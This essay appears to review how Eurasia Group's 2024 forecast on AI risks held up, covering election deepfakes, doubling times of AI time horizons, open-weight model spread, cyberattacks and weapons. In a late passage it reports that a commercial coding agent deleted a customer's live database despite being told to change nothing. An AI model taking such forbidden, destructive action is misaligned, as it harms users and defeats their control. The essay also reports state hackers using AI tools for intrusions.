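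Within three weeks of the calls, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on artificial voices in phone calls covered AI-generated ones, and it later fined Kramer $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, settled for $1 million. But a jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in June 2025, and he said he would not pay the fine (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). He testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI.

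PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* observed that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. AI also had little to do with two of the biggest falsehoods late in the American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's response to hurricanes.

### Pakistan, South Korea and Romania

GZERO Media judged the forecast more favorably in its December 2024 review, writing that AI had distorted politics "in places like Romania, South Korea, and Pakistan". It did not explain how, and the three cases are very different.

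In Pakistan, AI mainly helped Imran Khan, the former prime minister, reach voters while he was in jail during the February election. His party openly used a clone of his voice to deliver speeches based on notes he had passed to his lawyers. Deceptive recordings also circulated, in which Khan or his candidates seemed to call for a boycott of the vote, but candidates loyal to him still won more seats than any single party. The jailing of Khan, the main opposition leader, is more likely to have distorted the election than AI.

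From late January 2024, South Korea banned deepfakes in campaigning during the 90 days before an election. In less than three weeks, its election commission found 129 that broke the ban. The opposition won a large majority in April against the party of an unpopular president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and there is little sign that deepfakes contributed much to the result.

The crisis came in December, when Yoon declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament and the election commission. He later justified this partly by citing suspicions of election fraud, which right-wing YouTube channels had promoted for years. Disinformation may well have contributed to the crisis, but producing it did not require AI.

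Romania is the strongest evidence for the forecast. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few pollsters had taken seriously, won the first round of the presidential election in November. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, two days before the runoff. It cited undeclared campaign funding and the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence".

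The intelligence documents that preceded the ruling, however, mostly described thousands of coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers who promoted Georgescu. TikTok's recommendation system then spread his videos widely. Romanian officials suspected Russia but published little direct evidence. The campaign fits the "algorithm-driven" half of Bremmer and Kupchan's claim quite well, but not the "AI-created" half, because deepfakes were not central to it.

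So GZERO's verdict is true only in a loose sense. It also covered only part of the forecast, because the writer, who had contributed to *Top Risks* for years, did not mention whether governance had fallen behind or whether powerful AI had spread to new actors. In his own year-end video, Bremmer (2024) reviewed only the top three risks, but he said that the American election "did go off without a hitch" and that people accepted it as free and fair, which one would not expect after disinformation on an unprecedented scale.

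### Supply and demand

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study communication and misinformation, argue that the alarm was based on a mistaken assumption that supply limits misinformation, when the scarce resource is attention. Generative AI makes false content easier to produce, but it was already easy to produce and plentiful. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust, while a small, motivated minority seeks out most of the misinformation, so a larger supply mainly gives that minority more to choose from.

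Even people who see a false message may not act on it. Simon and Altay cite a review of 49 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. Stockwell similarly wrote for the Turing Institute that there was no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on the 2024 results, partly because the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

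This argument is strongest for national elections between well-known parties. Voters in a primary or local election know less about the candidates and have fewer fact-checkers to help them, as Stockwell warned. Romania's first round, in which an obscure candidate could rise within weeks, was closer to a primary or local election.

Simon and Altay also argue that large effects would have left traces, such as results that differed sharply from the polls. This argument is reasonable for mass persuasion, but polls are too imprecise to detect a shift of half a percentage point, which can decide a close race. Simon and Altay accept this limit, saying the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones.

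*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the shortage of deceptive deepfakes. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it to promote someone, because deception carried legal and reputational risks. If this is right, deceptive deepfakes were scarce in 2024 partly because people feared the consequences. In that case, Kramer's acquittal and unpaid fine are more worrying than the few calls he made.

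### Harms that election results do not show

Counts of fakes omit any that nobody detected, and private messages are particularly hard to study. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that their database might be missing many entries, though a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which covers a somewhat longer period, has only 133.

AI can also damage democracy without changing any votes. During the British campaign, people made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, several of whom described feeling distressed or sick. Stockwell warned that this could discourage women from standing for office. These deepfakes arguably do more serious harm than most of the political ones, since the victim suffers whether or not anyone believes the images.

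People can also now dismiss real evidence as fake, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Trump claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at one of her rallies, although thousands of people had been there and journalists had taken their own photographs. In Britain, social media users accused a real candidate of being an AI invention because his profile picture looked edited, and he received abuse as a result. Exaggerated warnings about AI probably make such claims easier to believe, so forecasts like Eurasia Group's may have contributed slightly to the distrust they predicted.

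*Brave New Ballot*, from IFES, an organization that supports elections around the world, argued that the mild effects of AI disinformation in 2024 were no reason to relax. That is fair, but it is advice about later elections and does not show that the forecast for 2024 was right.

### The World Economic Forum's similar warning

Two days after Eurasia Group published its list, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the following two years, based on a survey of about 1,500 experts and leaders. When asked which risks were most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, 53% of respondents chose AI-generated misinformation and disinformation, and only extreme weather ranked higher.

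Bremmer and Kupchan's claim was therefore bolder than the survey but not unusual. Kapoor and Narayanan criticized the Forum for treating AI as the problem when the deeper causes were polarization, distrust of the media and the decline of journalism. Simon and Altay add that strong warnings attract more attention than cautious ones. This applies at least as much to an annual list of top risks as to academics and technology companies.

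Both forecasts were wrong about the main threat for 2024. Venezuela's government did not need deepfakes to declare Nicolás Maduro re-elected that July without publishing detailed results. But Venezuelan journalists used AI-generated presenters to report the news while protecting themselves from reprisals.

### The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East

Bremmer and Kupchan also predicted that combatants and their supporters would increasingly use AI fakes to sway opinion and discredit real evidence. Combatants and their supporters did use such fakes. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) reported five operations that had used the company's models. One was Israeli. Its fake accounts posed as Jewish students and African Americans, among others, and praised Israel's military, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China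 and Israel*. Later that year, an Iranian operation wrote about Gaza from a different side.

OpenAI found no meaningful increase in the audiences of the five operations, and none relied on AI alone. The AI image of the Gaza war that probably reached the most people showed rows of tents spelling out "All eyes on Rafah", and was not a fake in the usual sense. Instagram users shared it more than 40 million times in May 2024. The entry also said AI was about to become "a principal risk shaping snap policy decisions", but there is no well-documented example of this from 2024.

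### Chatbot persuasion and later elections

Experiments with chatbots give more reason for concern than the fakes of 2024 do. Simon and Altay cite growing evidence that conversations with chatbots can change people's opinions, for example by weakening belief in conspiracy theories or prejudice toward undocumented immigrants. The chatbots seem to persuade by offering facts and answering each person's arguments. In the conspiracy study, the chatbot did not weaken people's belief in real conspiracies, such as the CIA's secret MK Ultra program. That is reassuring, although a chatbot can also select true facts that support a dubious position.

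Tailoring messages to individual voters looks less powerful than many people feared. Simon and Altay cite a study by Hackenburg and Margetts in which political messages written by GPT-4 were persuasive, but personalized versions did no better overall than generic ones. The AI messages also weren't necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages.

The experiments also paid people to talk to the chatbots, whereas a campaign would first have to persuade voters to do so. In 2025 this still cost more than conventional campaigning. Even so, Bremmer and Kupchan may have worried about the wrong use of the technology. A chatbot that makes good arguments in conversation could turn out to be more powerful than the bots they pictured flooding social media with fake images and recordings.

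The fakes have improved since 2024. The Turing Institute's security center, CETaS, found that people used AI in elections during 2025 to run financial scams, try to reduce turnout and spread more sophisticated disinformation. It also found that the actions of some political parties were making the problem worse, as were attempts to plant false information in the data chatbots rely on.

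## How fast AI improved and how far it spread

Bremmer thought technological speed was the most important of the four causes of the governance gap. It was also the only one Top Risks 2024 quantified, stating that AI capabilities were doubling roughly every six months, three times faster than Moore's law.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Bremmer told Big Think that the interval is 18 months. At that rate, the number grows by a factor of 2 in 18 months and 4 in three years. AI capability that doubled every six months would grow by a factor of 8 in 18 months and 64 in three years. A law that took three years to write and bring into force would then apply to systems 64 times as capable as the ones its drafters knew.

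### What was doubling

Bremmer and Kupchan did not say how they measured capabilities. On the day the report came out, Bremmer told TED that AI's "capacity", a word that could mean either computing power or ability, was doubling every six months.

The six-month figure must have come from somewhere other than *The AI power paradox*, an essay Bremmer had written for *Foreign Affairs* with Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) wrote that the computation used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade, and Bremmer repeated the tenfold figure in GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?* Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 12 / log₂10 ≈ 3.6 months. The essay also gave Moore's law as a doubling every two years, which would make a six-month doubling four times faster, not three.

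*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) is a better match. In it, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimated that the computation used to train 123 milestone AI systems doubled about every 18 months until 2010 and every six months from 2010 to 2022, the same ratio as in the forecast. Eurasia Group cited no source, so the link to this paper is a guess. For the largest models, which the forecast was about, the researchers found slower growth, with computation doubling about every ten months, but they had so few of these models that they thought the difference might be noise.

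If this is where the number came from, Bremmer and Kupchan treated a doubling of computation as a doubling of capability. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power of −0.05. Doubling the computation therefore cuts the error by a little over 3%. A reduction that small isn't a doubling of capability, though it can bring useful new abilities.

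It is not clear that anything deserves to be called general capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that saying how much AI has improved requires a scale on which every step is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same change in temperature, and that no such scale exists. Saying that AI's capability has doubled also requires the scale to have a true zero. Celsius doesn't have one, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

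### Time horizons

METR, the evaluation nonprofit, gets around part of this problem by measuring tasks in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation took nine minutes, for example, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies took eight hours. They then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

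p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of tasks the model can manage. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

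The horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for its o3, released in April 2025. Over that period it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, which includes six months (about 183 days). For 2024 alone, Kwa and colleagues got 143 days using that year's models, while the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 185 days, almost exactly what Bremmer and Kupchan had said.

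Progress has been faster since then. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with 228 tasks, including more long ones. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

| Source | What doubled | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
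| Top Risks 2024 | "Capabilities" | About 6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Training computation, 2010–2022 | About 6 months |
| Kwa and colleagues | Time horizon, 2019 to early 2025 | 6.8 months |
| Kwa and colleagues | Time horizon, 2024 models | 4.7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Time horizon since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Time horizon since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Time horizon, November 2026 report | 3.6 months |

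Bremmer and Kupchan were therefore about right for 2024 and too cautious for the two years after it. METR measured GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on its old and new sets of tasks. Doubling every six months would have multiplied the horizon by about 16 in those two years, but it grew 34-fold on the old tasks and 89-fold on the new ones.

The difference between 34 and 89 shows how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed doubling times by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

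Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take them 30. So going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Much of the growth in 2024 was in the easier range. METR's estimates for GPT-4o, released that May, run from five to nine minutes, and its estimate for o1, released in December, is about 39. The forecast was accurate for that year partly because these doublings were easier.

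The bigger weakness is that these are mostly well-specified software tasks that a computer can mark. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. METR's November tests also included work that needs judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff thought none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, though the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

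*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own employees use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about nine minutes. The comparison is harsh, since employees may set tasks that no model could complete, and METR did not measure the 26.7 hours itself. But these problems probably don't explain the whole gap. A six-month doubling was a good forecast for software tasks with checkable answers, but there is much less evidence that AI's capabilities in general grew that fast.

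### GPT-5

Bremmer and Kupchan expected GPT-5 in 2024, but OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. Bremmer had told Big Think that it would come out "in the coming months" and make GPT-4 look like a child's toy. In December 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the project was behind schedule and very expensive.

Much of the expected improvement came in models released before GPT-5. In 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o and then o1, its first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering. Models from Anthropic and Google also outperformed the original GPT-4 that year. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take people two hours and 17 minutes, against about five minutes for the first GPT-4. Bremmer's comparison was therefore fair on that measure. But Greenblatt saw no very large jump in 2025, because a series of models had already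 made most of the improvement.

The prediction that a new breakthrough would make GPT-5 obsolete within months was closer to being right. By November 2025 OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-5.1, and on METR's newer tasks Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes, compared with 214 for GPT-5. But the confidence intervals overlap, and a model that competitors have overtaken is still useful.

The delay also gave regulators time. GPT-5 came out five days after the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the organization also evaluated GPT-5 before its release for the risk of a catastrophic loss of control.

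### New countries and companies

Bremmer and Kupchan expected new countries and companies to "develop and acquire" breakthrough AI in 2024. They were right that these newcomers would acquire it, but mostly wrong that they would develop it.

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, an open-weight model whose largest version rivaled the leading closed models on many benchmarks. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 2 a day later, though only for research and other non-commercial uses. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Bremmer and Suleyman had expected the lag to be two or three years.

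The gap between the best open-weight and closed models then shrank further. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 the following month. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. By October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months. As of December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind the best closed models.

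But Meta is American and DeepSeek is Chinese, so the same two countries still dominated AI. Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from Europe. Mistral was the main exception, and it was already well known when the forecast appeared.

State-backed models also predated the forecast. The Technology Innovation Institute, funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. Its Falcon 2 models, from May 2024, were much smaller, with 11 billion parameters. That month IBM began offering ALLaM, an Arabic model from Saudi Arabia's state AI authority. These models were useful, especially in Arabic, but none was a breakthrough. The Gulf states gained more from deals with American companies, such as Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati firm G42 in April 2024. This fits the essay better than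 the forecast, since Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that most countries lacked the money and expertise to compete and would depend on a few rich companies and states for advanced AI.

Evidence of military interest was easier to find. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta said this broke its rules and the model was outdated. Within days, Meta announced that American defense and intelligence agencies could use Llama.

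The largest market shock came on 27 January 2025, just too late to count toward the 2024 forecast. As investors reacted to DeepSeek's progress, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, at the time the biggest one-day loss for any company.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and accidents

There is no well-documented case from 2024 of a rogue actor using an open-weight model to develop a new weapon. Two studies that January found little sign that the chatbots of the time would have helped much with biological weapons. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared attack plans from teams with and without access to a language model and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI gave half of 100 biology experts and students access to GPT-4, and their answers were slightly better than the other half's, but not by a statistically significant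 margin. Studies this small can miss a real effect, and their results apply only to the models they tested.

Developers were more worried about later models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions that July. These models were closed, so their developers could block dangerous requests, but users can remove such safeguards from open-weight models. If open models of similar ability follow within months, Bremmer and Kupchan's concern looks better founded now than it did in 2024.

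AI's use in cyberattacks is much better documented. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models, mostly for routine work such as research, translation and fixing code. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few, with AI doing 80–90% of the work.

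A year later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Bremmer had warned Big Think of cyberattacks "far greater than anything we've seen before". That was wrong for 2024, but by late 2026 it reasonably described the number of attacks, though less so their sophistication.

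The prediction about accidents has the least support. Stanford's AI Index reported 233 AI incidents in 2024, a rise of 56%, but the count covers every kind of harm, including deepfakes, and does not separate out open models. In one of the best-known accidents since then, Replit's commercial coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025 after being told to change nothing.

### Limits on the spread

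Bremmer claims that the most advanced AI, unlike nuclear weapons, cannot be contained. He bases this on *The AI power paradox*, in which he and Suleyman had argued that AI is far easier to develop, steal and copy than nuclear weapons, and that private companies control it. Governments can restrict the advanced chips needed to train a leading model, but running a finished model takes far fewer of them.

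The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since October 2022. The controls seem to have slowed DeepSeek without stopping it. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the original rules, and Washington barred it from China in 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

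Withholding a model's weights also delays its spread, but only if everyone who has a copy keeps it private. Meta's first Llama model leaked online within days of its release to researchers in 2023, as Bremmer and Suleyman noted, and in January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. Competitors can also imitate a model without its weights. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

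Bremmer was right that many models will eventually be able to do whatever one model can do. But he made the claim about the most advanced models, which companies, and briefly in June 2026 the US government, have managed to hold back. A short delay matters more when AI improves quickly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model seven months behind the best can handle tasks only about a quarter as long. But defenders would also have only seven months to prepare for open models that match today's best closed ones.
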